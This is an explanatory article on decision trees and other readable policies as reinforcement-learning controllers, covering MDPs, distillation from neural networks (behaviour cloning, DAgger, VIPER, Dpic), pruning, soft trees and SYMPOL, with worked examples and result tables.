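# Decision trees and other transparent models as controllers, and what their transparency costs

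## What is a controller, and what makes one transparent?

A controller is a rule that repeatedly turns measurements into actions while a machine or process runs. Thermostats and the software that keeps a drone level are both controllers. Engineers write many controllers by hand, but in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm finds the rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The rules that score best are usually neural networks, long chains of arithmetic that nobody can read as rules. The best-known readable alternative is the decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of simple comparisons.

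### Control as repeated decisions

For example, a simple heating controller might read the room and outdoor temperatures every ten minutes and set the heater to off, low or high. The two temperatures are the state, and the heater setting is the action. The change from one state to the next is the transition. The room temperature ten minutes later depends on the state, the action and partly on chance, since somebody may open a window. The designer also gives each step a score, called the reward, which falls by one point for each degree the room is above or below 20 °C, and by a further half point for low heat or a full point for high heat.

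A Markov decision process (MDP) combines these parts into one mathematical object made up of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The assumption fails if the sensors miss something that affects what happens next, such as how warm the walls are. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the general case, in which the system keeps an internal state and updates it after each observation. The MDP is the simpler case in which the observation reveals the whole state.

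A policy, written π, maps each state to an action; "policy" and "controller" are two words for the same rule. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode, usually with the discount:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, rewards of −3, −2 and −1 give a return of −3 − 1.8 − 0.81 = −5.61. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return. The Q-value refines this to single decisions. It is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following π from then on, and it satisfies

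Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, π(s′))],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the chances of the transition. Suppose that on a freezing evening "high" has a Q-value of −6 and "off" has −15. One wrong setting then costs nine points, even if the policy behaves perfectly afterwards. On a mild afternoon the two values may nearly coincide, and the choice hardly matters.

A policy may also be random, with a probability for each action, but a standard MDP always has a deterministic policy that is optimal in every state, as the survey chapter *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. So a designer who considers only rules that map each state to one action loses nothing in principle. However, the result does not guarantee that any good rule is short.

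### Why the usual learned policy is a network

A table with one row per state works for a handful of states, but it quickly becomes too large as state variables are added. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that researchers use as a standard test, has 17 continuous state variables, and dividing each into only ten intervals would give 10¹⁷ rows. For such problems, researchers approximate the policy or the Q-values with a neural network (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

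Neural networks are attractive in large part because they are easy to train. A network's output changes smoothly with its weights, so an algorithm can compute which way to adjust each one to raise the return. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that trees are discontinuous and difficult to train with gradient methods, because their comparisons are hard steps. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) adopts a view from earlier work on compressing models, that networks perform better because they are easier to train and not because they can represent more. If that is right, a good readable policy may exist for a task on which nobody has managed to train one.

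Policy networks are hard to understand. In cart-pole, a standard exercise, a cart must balance a hinged pole by moving left or right, and the state has only four variables. A modest network for this task, with two hidden layers of 64 units, contains 4,610 weights and offsets. Anyone can print them, but nearly all of them affect every decision, and no single weight represents a condition such as "the pole leans left". *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for anyone to understand from those that a company keeps secret. Policy networks are the first kind, even when their owners publish everything.

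### Trees and other readable forms

A decision tree starts with one test, at its root. Each test compares a quantity with a threshold and has two branches, and each branch leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds an action. The depth of the tree is the largest number of tests on any path from root to leaf. Some authors report a tree's size as its number of leaves, others as its number of tests or its total number of nodes. A tree with K leaves has K − 1 tests and 2K − 1 nodes in total, so a full tree of depth 3 has eight leaves, seven tests and fifteen nodes.

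The invented heating controller could have this tree:

```
if room temperature ≤ 19 °C:
    if outdoor temperature ≤ 0 °C:  high
    else:                           low
else:                               off
```

It has two tests, three leaves and a depth of 2. If the room is at 17 °C and the air outside is at −4 °C, the first test holds because 17 is below 19, and the second holds because −4 is below 0, so the heater goes to high. If the room is at 21 °C instead, the first test fails and the heater switches off after a single comparison, so the outdoor temperature doesn't affect the decision.

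This is an axis-aligned tree, in which each test compares one variable with one threshold. In a plot of room temperature against outdoor temperature, its boundaries run parallel to the axes. A rule such as "heat when the room is less than 15 degrees warmer than outdoors" has a slanted boundary, which an axis-aligned tree can only approximate with a staircase of many tests. An oblique tree can represent this rule with one test, because its tests compare a weighted sum of variables with a threshold. Weighted sums of many variables soon become hard to interpret, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, allow only differences between two variables. In the video game Pong, for example, the player's current coordinate minus its previous one is how far the paddle has just moved, which most readers will easily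 understand.

A leaf can hold a fixed action or a linear function that computes the action from the state. Fixed actions suit a heater with three settings but not a motor with a continuous range of forces, because the tree can produce only as many forces as it has leaves. Bastani and colleagues balanced the pole in cart-pole with a tree that had one test and two linear leaves. Vos and Verwer regard trees with linear leaves as hard to interpret. That seems harsh for a tree with only two, but the objection gets stronger as the number of leaves grows.

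Without any tests, what remains is a linear policy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one in full for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. From position p and velocity v it computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
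- no push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At p = −0.5 and v = 0.02, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. At the same position with v = −0.02, they are about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. In both states the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which is sensible for a car that needs momentum. The nine coefficients determine this strategy, but most people would have to try some numbers to notice it.

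Rule lists are closer to ordinary language. Rudin gives one for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested within two years: predict arrest for a man aged 18 to 20; otherwise for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; otherwise for anyone with more than three. The order matters because the first rule that fits decides. A rule list can serve as a controller if each rule ends in an action. Short programs are more flexible because they can include arithmetic and named sub-steps. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) wrote policies in a small purpose-built language and tested them on driving a simulated racing car. These forms overlap (the heating tree above is already a program), but trees are the most common in the literature. Saulières's table of interpretable policies lists 27 works that use them, more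 than for any other form.

### A readable policy versus an explained one

A policy is transparent if a person can read the rule it follows. Much research on explainable AI instead leaves an opaque model in control and adds an explanation afterwards. For a network that plays a video game, the explanation might be a map of the pixels that most affected its move. The map doesn't show how the network used those pixels.

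Other explanations consist of a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and Rudin's objection applies most directly to these. The imitation cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, people could use it and discard the original. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. Even an imitation that agrees closely with the original can misrepresent how it works. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that relies on race could reproduce the model's predictions accurately. A defendant would then hear that the prediction was based on race, although the original model never used race as an input.

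Rudin's argument is about courts and hospitals, but it also applies to control. The complication is that many trees in this field are imitations of networks, and whether her objection applies to such a tree depends on whether the tree or the network controls the machine. While the network is in control, the tree only describes it, perhaps wrongly. Once the tree takes over, the machine follows the tree's rules, so any difference from the network changes its behaviour, which may raise or lower the return. Rudin recommends using readable models from the start, and she denies that this must reduce accuracy.

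### What a person can follow

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, offers two terms that are more precise than "readable". A model is simulatable if a person, given an input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The heating tree is both. A tree over anonymous sensor channels might be simulatable but not decomposable, because a person could follow the test "channel 7 ≤ 0.31" without being able to say what it was for.

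Lipton also noticed that a tree's simulatability can mean either how long a single path takes to follow or how long the whole model takes to read. The two differ because the work of reaching one output grows much more slowly than the tree. The largest tree that Bastani and colleagues report, for HalfCheetah, has 9,757 nodes, of which 4,878 are tests, and its longest path must contain at least 13 tests. A patient person could trace one action, but reading the whole tree is not feasible. The tree is not decomposable either, because its 17 state variables have on average about 290 thresholds each, far too many for anyone to give a reason for every one. Lipton concludes that no family of models is intrinsically interpretable and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. This is why *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a study of readable prediction models, caps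 the depth of its trees.

Some of this bulk comes from the fitting procedure rather than the task. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, let their trees grow to as many as 1,024 leaves. The cart-pole tree grew far larger than necessary, and pruning cut it to six leaves without loss of performance. A large tree is therefore weak evidence that a task needs a complicated rule.

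Lipton was writing about single predictions, but a controller's behavior over many steps is harder to understand. A person can read the whole heating tree and still not know whether the room will settle near 19 °C or swing around it, because that also depends on how fast the room warms and cools, which the tree doesn't describe. Even when the rule is transparent, working out its consequences over a hundred steps requires simulation or proof.

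The other reason to use trees is verification, which means proving mathematically that a policy satisfies a stated property, such as never letting the pole fall, for every state in a stated set. An axis-aligned tree divides the state space into boxes and takes one fixed action in each, a structure that automatic solvers handle well. Bastani and colleagues chose trees for this purpose, not to make the policy readable. Their tree for Pong has 769 nodes, too many to be readable, but for a given state their software can compute in under three seconds how far the inputs can shift before the action changes.

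Verma and colleagues hoped for a policy that people could read and solvers could verify, and a very small tree can offer both. For larger trees, the two aims favour different designs. Solvers routinely handle oblique tests and linear leaves because both use linear arithmetic, but a human reader has to weigh several quantities at once. A reader who does not know what the variables measure can do little with even a three-leaf tree, though this makes no difference to a solver.

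## How is a trained network copied into a decision tree?

Distillation trains a tree to copy a policy that already works, which is easier than training the tree on the task directly. The trained network is the teacher and the tree is the student. Reinforcement learning normally has no labels showing which action to take in each state, but a program can feed the teacher any state and record its action as the label. The program can collect as many labelled examples as needed this way and pass them to an ordinary tree-learning algorithm. The remaining difficulty is choosing which states to collect and how much weight to give each one.

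### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The teacher performs the task for many episodes, a program records each state with the teacher's action, and a learner fits the student to these pairs. This treats control as an ordinary prediction problem and ignores the effect of each action on the next state. One wrong action may take the student to a state the teacher never visited. The training data contain nothing like that state, so the student's next action is likely to be wrong too.

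*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on how much worse the student can perform than the teacher. Suppose an episode has T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the student differs from the teacher in a share ε of the states that the teacher visits. The student's total penalty can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε. With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 40 points. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the gap would be at most 0.2 points.

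More data of the same kind does not help. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart around a floating track in Super Tux Kart and fitted a linear controller to the recordings. The controller kept falling off the track no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were all alike and hardly ever showed the driver recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles. Its teacher always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so no example showed what to do right next to one.

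Readable students have the same problem. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) copied networks into ordered lists of threshold rules and tested them on LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land softly. The teacher scored 221, while the cloned lists crashed and scored between −467 and −240. They crashed even though their agreement with the teacher, measured on held-out states the teacher had visited, rose as the rules became finer. On Acrobot, in which a two-link pendulum must swing upwards, cloning worked almost as well as more careful methods, probably because a later push can make up for a bad one.

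### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which collects the states that the student visits:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first student.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of those states with the action the teacher would have taken there.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, fit a new student, and return to step 2.

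If an early student drifts towards the edge of the track, the next dataset contains states near the edge, each with the teacher's correction. After a set number of rounds, the program keeps the student that performed best in validation. In the kart game, 15 rounds of DAgger produced a controller that never fell off the track. DAgger is well suited to distillation because a network can label thousands of states with very little computation, whereas a human teacher would have to label them by hand.

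The guarantee also improves with enough rounds, because the extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is now an error rate on states that the students themselves visited. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the episode, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

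Experiments mostly favour DAgger. In a 2025 comparison of imitation methods, Kohler and colleagues found behaviour cloning less efficient than DAgger on average across tasks and types of student. On LunarLander, Garrido-Merchán's rule lists scored 155 with DAgger at the finest resolution, below the teacher's 221.

### How CART grows the tree

DAgger works with any learner that can fit labelled examples. For trees, the usual choice is CART (classification and regression trees), an algorithm from 1984. CART starts with all the examples in one group, tries every variable with every useful threshold, and keeps the test that best separates the actions. It then repeats this in each of the two new groups until it reaches a size limit or a group contains only one action. Each final group becomes a leaf, which outputs the most common action among its examples.

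CART usually measures separation with the Gini index, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group's examples that have action k. The index is 0 when all the examples have the same action. A group of ten states, eight labelled "left" and two "right", has an index of 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. One test puts five lefts on one side and three lefts and two rights on the other. The indices are 0 and 0.48, which average 0.24, so the test improves the separation. Another test puts four lefts and one right on each side, and the average stays at 0.32.

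Counting errors would not distinguish the two tests, because "left" remains the majority action in every branch and two states are misclassified either way. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) shows that such ties can make the choice of test arbitrary and lead to a bad tree. Curved measures such as entropy or the Gini index avoid the problem.

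CART is greedy, meaning it picks each test for its immediate benefit and never changes it later. If two tests are useful only in combination, CART may choose neither, so the tree it returns may not be the best of its size.

### VIPER

DAgger with CART treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018 and the usual baseline for later work, also takes into account how much a mistake costs. Let V(s) be the return to expect from state s if the teacher makes all the decisions. If the student takes action a there and the teacher handles everything afterwards, the expected loss is V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q is the teacher's Q-value. Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses add up exactly:

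return lost = T × average of [V(s) − Q(s, student's action)] over the states the student visits.

DAgger gets the states right but ignores the size of the loss. CART, for its part, only needs to know whether an action matches its label. VIPER therefore gives each state a weight equal to the largest loss possible there:

weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q-value in s.

Suppose there are two actions, with Q-values (10, 9.8) in one state and (10, 0) in another. The teacher takes the first action in both, so V is 10 in both. The weights are 10 − 9.8 = 0.2 and 10 − 0 = 10, so VIPER is 50 times as likely to sample the second state for training. The few tests in a small tree will then go toward choosing the right action in the second state.

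The full loop has five steps:

1. Start with an empty dataset and use the teacher as the current policy.
2. Run the current policy for M episodes, label every visited state with the teacher's action, and add the pairs to the dataset.
3. Draw a new training set from the dataset, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to this training set with CART and make it the current policy.
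5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 N times and return the tree that does best in cross-validation.

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten episodes. Because VIPER samples by weight, CART needs no changes. When a teacher outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability as the Q-value. An action with a probability of 1% then gives a weight of about 4.6. This weight reflects how unlikely the network is to choose an action, which may not match how much reward the action would lose.

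To show why costs matter, Bastani and colleagues constructed a task that amounts to a corridor. With their parameters at k = 9, T = 30 and α = 0.5, the cells run from −9 to 9, and the agent starts in cell 0 with 30 steps. Stepping down from cell −8 leads to a reward of 30, and reaching cell 9 earns 29.5. The teacher walks left to cell −8 and steps down. Now compare two very simple students:

- "Always left" matches the teacher in nine of its ten decisions. Its one error is to walk past cell −8, and it earns 0.
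- "Always right" matches the teacher in one of its ten decisions, in cell 9, and earns 29.5.

Counting disagreements with the teacher ranks "always left" above "always right", even though "always left" earns nothing. Using the exact losses ranks them correctly. "Always left" loses 30 points in cell −8, while "always right" loses nothing until cell 8, where it loses half a point. Before cell 8 it loses nothing because the teacher could still turn around and collect the 30 points.

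However, the example supports the exact loss better than it supports VIPER's weight. Stepping down in the wrong cell ends the episode with nothing, so the worst action lowers the return by 30 in every cell except the two at the ends. The weights are almost all equal, so "always left" would still score better on a weighted count of errors. The weight works well when the likely mistake is also the worst one, which is always the case with two actions.

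### What the performance bound covers

Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, Q-DAgger (DAgger with the weighted loss) will with high probability produce a student that loses at most about Tε compared with the teacher. ε is the lowest average weighted loss that any policy of the permitted form can achieve on the collected states. The factor u no longer appears because the weights already account for how much a mistake matters.

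Suppose a cart-pole episode lasts 200 steps and earns one point per step, so a single bad push can lose up to 200 points. For a student that errs in 1% of states, DAgger's bound allows a loss of 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400 points, twice the highest possible return. If all the errors occur in states where the worst action loses one point, the weighted loss is 0.01 and the new bound allows a loss of only 2 points. The new bound is no more useful than the old one if the errors occur where a mistake makes the pole fall at once.

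The bound does not apply to trees. Its proof needs a no-regret learner, one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Learners with this guarantee rely on a convex loss, where moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. A tree's loss is not convex, because the hard steps in its tests make the loss jump. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and use CART inside the loop as a heuristic. Garrido-Merchán overstates the result by crediting VIPER with a return bound "for the tree student".

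Even a perfect tree learner may be unable to match the teacher closely with a very small tree, such as one with eight leaves. In that case, ε is large and the bound permits a large loss.

### How small the trees are

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with plain DAgger on a version of Atari Pong whose state consists of numbers such as the ball's position and velocity. Scores run from −21 to 21, and the teacher scored a perfect 21. They trained trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score:

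| Score reached | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

In Pong, VIPER's tree is about a tenth the size of DAgger's for a perfect score of 21, and 1/27 the size for a score of 20. Going from 20 to 21 makes VIPER's tree six times as large. Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's advantage probably comes from accuracy in critical states. That is plausible because most paddle movements matter little until the ball arrives.

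In cart-pole, VIPER needed only three nodes, a single test and two fixed pushes, to keep the pole up for all 200 steps while the cart moved to the right. The tree's small size owes more to the simplicity of cart-pole than to VIPER. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) used only behaviour cloning on the standard version of the task and still found a tree with three tests that earned the full 200.

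Later work makes it doubtful that the weighting itself contributes much. In their 2024 work on programmatic trees, Kohler and colleagues repeated the comparison on the original Atari Pong rather than Bastani and colleagues' own implementation. Trees of equal size performed about the same on average with and without Q-values. In Garrido-Merchán's experiments, his rule lists scored 78.5 points below DAgger trees on cart-pole and 76.2 below VIPER trees, so the two kinds of tree must have scored almost the same. In the 2025 comparison by Kohler and colleagues, Q-DAgger did best on Atari games with object coordinates as inputs, but plain DAgger did best on simulated robots.

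Weighting can even lower returns when the data come only from the teacher. Li and colleagues tested this offline version of VIPER on cart-pole, MountainCar and Acrobot, with six tree sizes each. Plain behaviour cloning had a higher average return in 13 of the 18 comparisons and tied in two. Many of the differences are small, but they don't suggest that weighting helps. The case for collecting the student's own states is much stronger than the case for VIPER's weights. Vos and Verwer also found better trees of the same size than VIPER's, and VIPER fails on a small grid task called Frozen Lake.

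### Why fidelity is a poor guide to return

Fidelity is the share of states in which student and teacher choose the same action. It is easy to compute, but the return a student loses depends on which states it visits and how much worse its actions there are than the teacher's, and fidelity can miss both.

Fidelity measured on the teacher's states is a poor guide to how a student will perform if it reaches other states. The crashed landers above are one example, and Li and colleagues report another from Pong, where a tree from offline VIPER had the same fidelity as its rivals but scored −7.6 against 21.0. Dahlin and colleagues instead measured fidelity over an even grid of cart-pole states. They found no clear link between fidelity and return for soft trees, whose tests give probabilities rather than a definite yes or no. They suspect this is because many grid points lie in regions that a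 competent controller rarely enters.

Disagreements with the teacher also vary greatly in how much they affect the return, and some improve it. Garrido-Merchán built a grid task with a key, a door and only 16,944 reachable states, few enough to compute returns exactly. His rule lists disagreed with a well-trained teacher in about 5% of states, weighted by how often the teacher visits them. A worst-case bound based only on this rate allows a loss of about 990 points, although the best possible return is 0.81. The rule lists actually scored 0.07 higher than the teacher. In a second task of this kind, a rule list agreed with the teacher in 91% of states and decision trees in nearly 99%, yet the list did as well as the trees on larger grids that neither had seen in training.

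Fidelity is still informative at the extremes. Dahlin and colleagues found that in a car-racing game, some students that agreed with the network in up to about 60% of states could barely drive, while trees with near-perfect agreement matched its score. On MountainCar, fidelity predicted return better than a comparison of the policies' estimated values did. A student that agrees with the network in every state it visits will earn the same return. When agreement is less than complete, the only good way to find a tree's return is to run it and add up the rewards.

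### Splits that use the cost of every action

VIPER gives important states more weight when training the tree, but it treats all wrong actions in a state as equally bad. Li and colleagues' method, Dpic, changes the tree learner itself, giving each action in each state its own penalty, V(s) − Q(s, a). The learner chooses tests that separate these penalties well, and each leaf takes the action with the lowest total penalty.

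The difference becomes clear when one leaf has to cover two states. Suppose the actions are left, stay and right, with Q-values (10, 9.8, 0) in one state and (0, 9.8, 10) in the other. The teacher chooses left in the first and right in the second. VIPER gives both states a weight of 10, and since "stay" never appears as a label, the leaf must choose left or right and lose 10 points in one of the states. Under Dpic, left and right each lose 10 points in total, while "stay" loses 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the leaf chooses "stay". This is clearly the best choice, although its fidelity is zero because it matches the teacher in neither state.

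Dpic trains only on the teacher's states. Li and colleagues argue that DAgger's extra states can distort the tree, since the teacher would never encounter some of them. Leaving those states out is safe only if the student stays close to the teacher's path, which a small tree may not do, so they added a second version with a small penalty for each disagreement with the teacher. By their count, one of the two versions, with or without VIPER's resampling, had the best return in 15 of the 18 cases. On Pong, with a size limit of 80, Dpic performed about as well as standard VIPER and visited states much more like the teacher's. The gains were smaller on a commercial fighting game with about 200 state variables, where the penalised version averaged 195 and behaviour cloning 188, with standard deviations of 12 and 19.

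### Pruning a finished tree

Pruning removes the surplus tests that distillation often leaves in a tree. The pruning methods that Ringer and Tokic published in 2026 all replace a test with a single leaf if both its branches end in the same action, which never changes the policy. Two of the methods then apply standard criteria that don't take the return into account. One cuts the tree at a maximum depth, and the other turns a node into a leaf once its Gini index is low enough.

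Their third method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning, does take it into account. It runs the policy, counts the visits to each node, and tries to delete the least-visited nodes in a batch. For a tree with 1,024 leaves, the first batch has 32 nodes. The method then runs the smaller tree and measures its return. If the return is too low, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, until it has isolated the nodes the tree needs. After each successful deletion, it tidies the tree and counts the visits again. When no candidates remain, it tries once more to delete the nodes it had kept, because other deletions may have made them unnecessary.

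The minimum acceptable return depends on the returns of the original tree and the last accepted tree. Suppose the original tree earns 500, and the user allows a drop of 2% per step and 10% overall. If the last accepted tree earned 480, the next must earn at least 470. If it earned 455, the next must earn at least 450, the overall floor. If it earned 510 by luck, the requirement is capped at 490 so that one good result does not block all further pruning.

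This process does not use the teacher, so pruning can make the tree act less like the teacher as long as the return holds up. Garrido-Merchán likewise edits his rule lists and keeps only the edits that raise the exact return. When the lists started as copies of a deliberately undertrained network, these edits reached the best possible return in 14 of 15 runs, while agreement with the network was only about 71%.

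Pruning by visits is risky for a controller because the policy rarely uses its branches for emergencies. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they check the return after each deletion. But this check can protect a branch only if the emergency occurs during the test episodes. Otherwise, deleting the branch does not lower the measured return, and the method will remove it.

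## Can a tree be trained on the task without a network to copy?

Several methods train a tree directly on the reward, with no teacher. They are less common than distillation; of the 27 works on tree policies in Saulières's survey, 10 learn the tree directly and 17 fit it to an existing policy. A weak teacher cannot limit a tree trained directly, but the algorithms that train networks so well do not work on an ordinary tree.

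### Why gradients miss a hard threshold

Policy-gradient methods train a policy that gives each action a probability. After a batch of episodes, the algorithm changes each parameter θ in proportion to

Σ A · ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂θ,

where the sum runs over the steps taken and A, the advantage, is how much better the action turned out than expected. Actions that went well become more likely. In a network, nearly every weight receives a correction this way.

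In the heating tree, the first test compares the room temperature with 19 °C. If the room is at 17 °C, the test gives the same result whether the threshold is 18.5, 19 or 19.5, so the action probabilities stay the same and their derivative with respect to the threshold is zero. The derivative is zero in every other state too, except at exactly 19 °C, where the output jumps and has no derivative. The algorithm can therefore adjust the probabilities in the leaves, but it gets no information about how to change the thresholds. The return does depend on them, since a threshold of 12 °C would leave the room cold. The formula doesn't capture this because it uses only the states the policy visited, one at a time. Choosing which variable to test is harder still, because there is nothing halfway between "room temperature" and "outdoor temperature".

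### Soft trees and what hardening does to them

A soft tree replaces each yes-or-no test with a smooth one. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, used nodes of the form

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ))),

where x is the state, β holds one weight per variable, φ is the threshold and α sets how steep the transition is. The "true" branch counts with weight μ and the "false" branch with weight 1 − μ, so the output is an average over all the leaves. Every parameter now has a gradient. Silva and colleagues trained these trees with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

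They chose policy gradients after studying a corridor of four states in which the best threshold is 2.5. When the tree learned Q-values, the updates cancelled out at five thresholds, only one of which was correct. With policy gradients, they cancelled out at only one, about 2.465. The example is tiny, but it shows that a smooth tree can still get stuck at a wrong threshold.

A soft tree is hard to read, because each node mixes several variables and every leaf contributes to every action. Silva and colleagues therefore harden it after training:

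1. In each node, keep only the variable with the largest weight.
2. Divide φ by that weight to get an ordinary threshold.
3. In each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

Suppose a node in cart-pole has weights of 0.6 on the pole's angle and 0.5 on its angular velocity, with φ = 0.2 and α = 5. The "true" leaf pushes right with probability 0.9, and the "false" leaf with probability 0.2. In a state with angle 0.1 and velocity 0.8, the weighted sum is 0.46, so μ is about 0.79 and the soft tree pushes right with probability 0.75. Hardening drops the velocity and leaves the test "angle > 0.33", which this state fails, so the hardened tree always pushes left here. That is the wrong direction, because the pole is nearly upright but falling quickly to the right.

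Hardening the tree can change the action even if the node uses only one variable. With μ = 0.55 and leaves that push right with probabilities 0.55 and 0.1, the soft tree pushes right 35% of the time. The hardened tree takes the "true" branch and always pushes right.

Silva and colleagues measured the loss on four tasks:

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 |
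| LunarLander | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

Hardening barely lowers the score on cart-pole but lowers it by 186 points on LunarLander. The soft tree's apparent success on LunarLander is also partly due to a weak baseline, since Garrido-Merchán's teacher scored more than twice as much. The wildfire result is more convincing. Two drones must stay close to two spreading fires, and the hardened tree does much better than the network without using the actions "south" and "east". It doesn't need them because the simulated fires always spread to the north-west.

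The cart-pole result may not be reliable. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) hardened soft trees that had also scored 500, and the score fell to 128. On Pendulum, where a motor must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, the return fell from −310 to −1,343. Tree size may explain part of the disagreement, because a larger tree has more nodes at which hardening can change the decision. Silva and colleagues reported their best agents from a range of sizes up to 32 leaves, while Marton and colleagues used a depth of 7, which allows 128 leaves.

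### SYMPOL

Marton and colleagues' own method, SYMPOL, avoids the conversion by keeping the tree hard throughout training. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every state variable. To choose an action, the program does the following at each node:

1. It selects the variable with the highest score.
2. It subtracts that variable's threshold from its value and puts the difference through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that soft trees use.
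3. It rounds the result to 0 or 1, which sends the state down exactly one branch.

Every action in training therefore comes from an ordinary axis-aligned tree. The program computes the corrections from the gradient of the underlying smooth functions, leaving out the rounding and the selection. This is called straight-through estimation.

Suppose the variable has the value 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5. The sigmoid of −0.2 is 0.45, which rounds to 0. The rounded value has a derivative of zero, so the program instead uses the sigmoid's slope at this point, which is 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.25. If an action went better than expected and the other branch makes it more likely, the update lowers the threshold. After enough such updates, the threshold drops below 0.3 and the state changes branch. Each update is only a guess, because the return may not change at all until the threshold crosses a visited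 state, and then it may jump in either direction.

Training a tree is also less stable than training a network, because a change near the root sends many states to different leaves at once. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. It also keeps shrinking the variable scores and leaf values so that the tree can still switch to another variable late in training. A separate neural network, the critic, estimates the returns that the algorithm uses to compute the advantages. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes tests in which performance suffered most without this separate critic. SYMPOL therefore needs a network during training, but the network never chooses an action and is not part of the finished controller.

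Marton and colleagues trained each method five times for a million steps and tested each result in five episodes. The distilled trees in this table have a maximum depth of 8:

| Task | SYMPOL | Hardened soft tree | Distilled tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 128 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −205 | −75 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −221 | −150 | 241 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 | −10 | 96 | 95 |
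| Pendulum | −323 | −1,343 | −854 | −191 |

SYMPOL clearly beats hardening. Its advantage over distillation comes mainly from LunarLander and Pendulum. VIPER did little better than plain distillation on the three tasks where it applies. SYMPOL's trees are also smaller, averaging 50.5 nodes after redundant branches are removed, compared with 291.6 for the distilled trees. They are still not minimal, since on cart-pole they averaged 39 nodes, compared with 11 for Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree.

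The method is limited on LunarLander, where SYMPOL's tree is the best of the readable policies but scores 298 points less than the network. Garrido-Merchán's distilled lists show that threshold rules can do much better on this task, though they may need many more rules to do so.

Marton and colleagues emphasise that SYMPOL has no "information loss", which they measure as the gap between the policy during training and the policy in use. The gap is close to zero because SYMPOL trains and uses the same tree. Soft trees that are never hardened also have almost no gap, but they scored −124 on LunarLander. A small gap is therefore evidence that nothing went wrong in the conversion, but not that training found a good tree.

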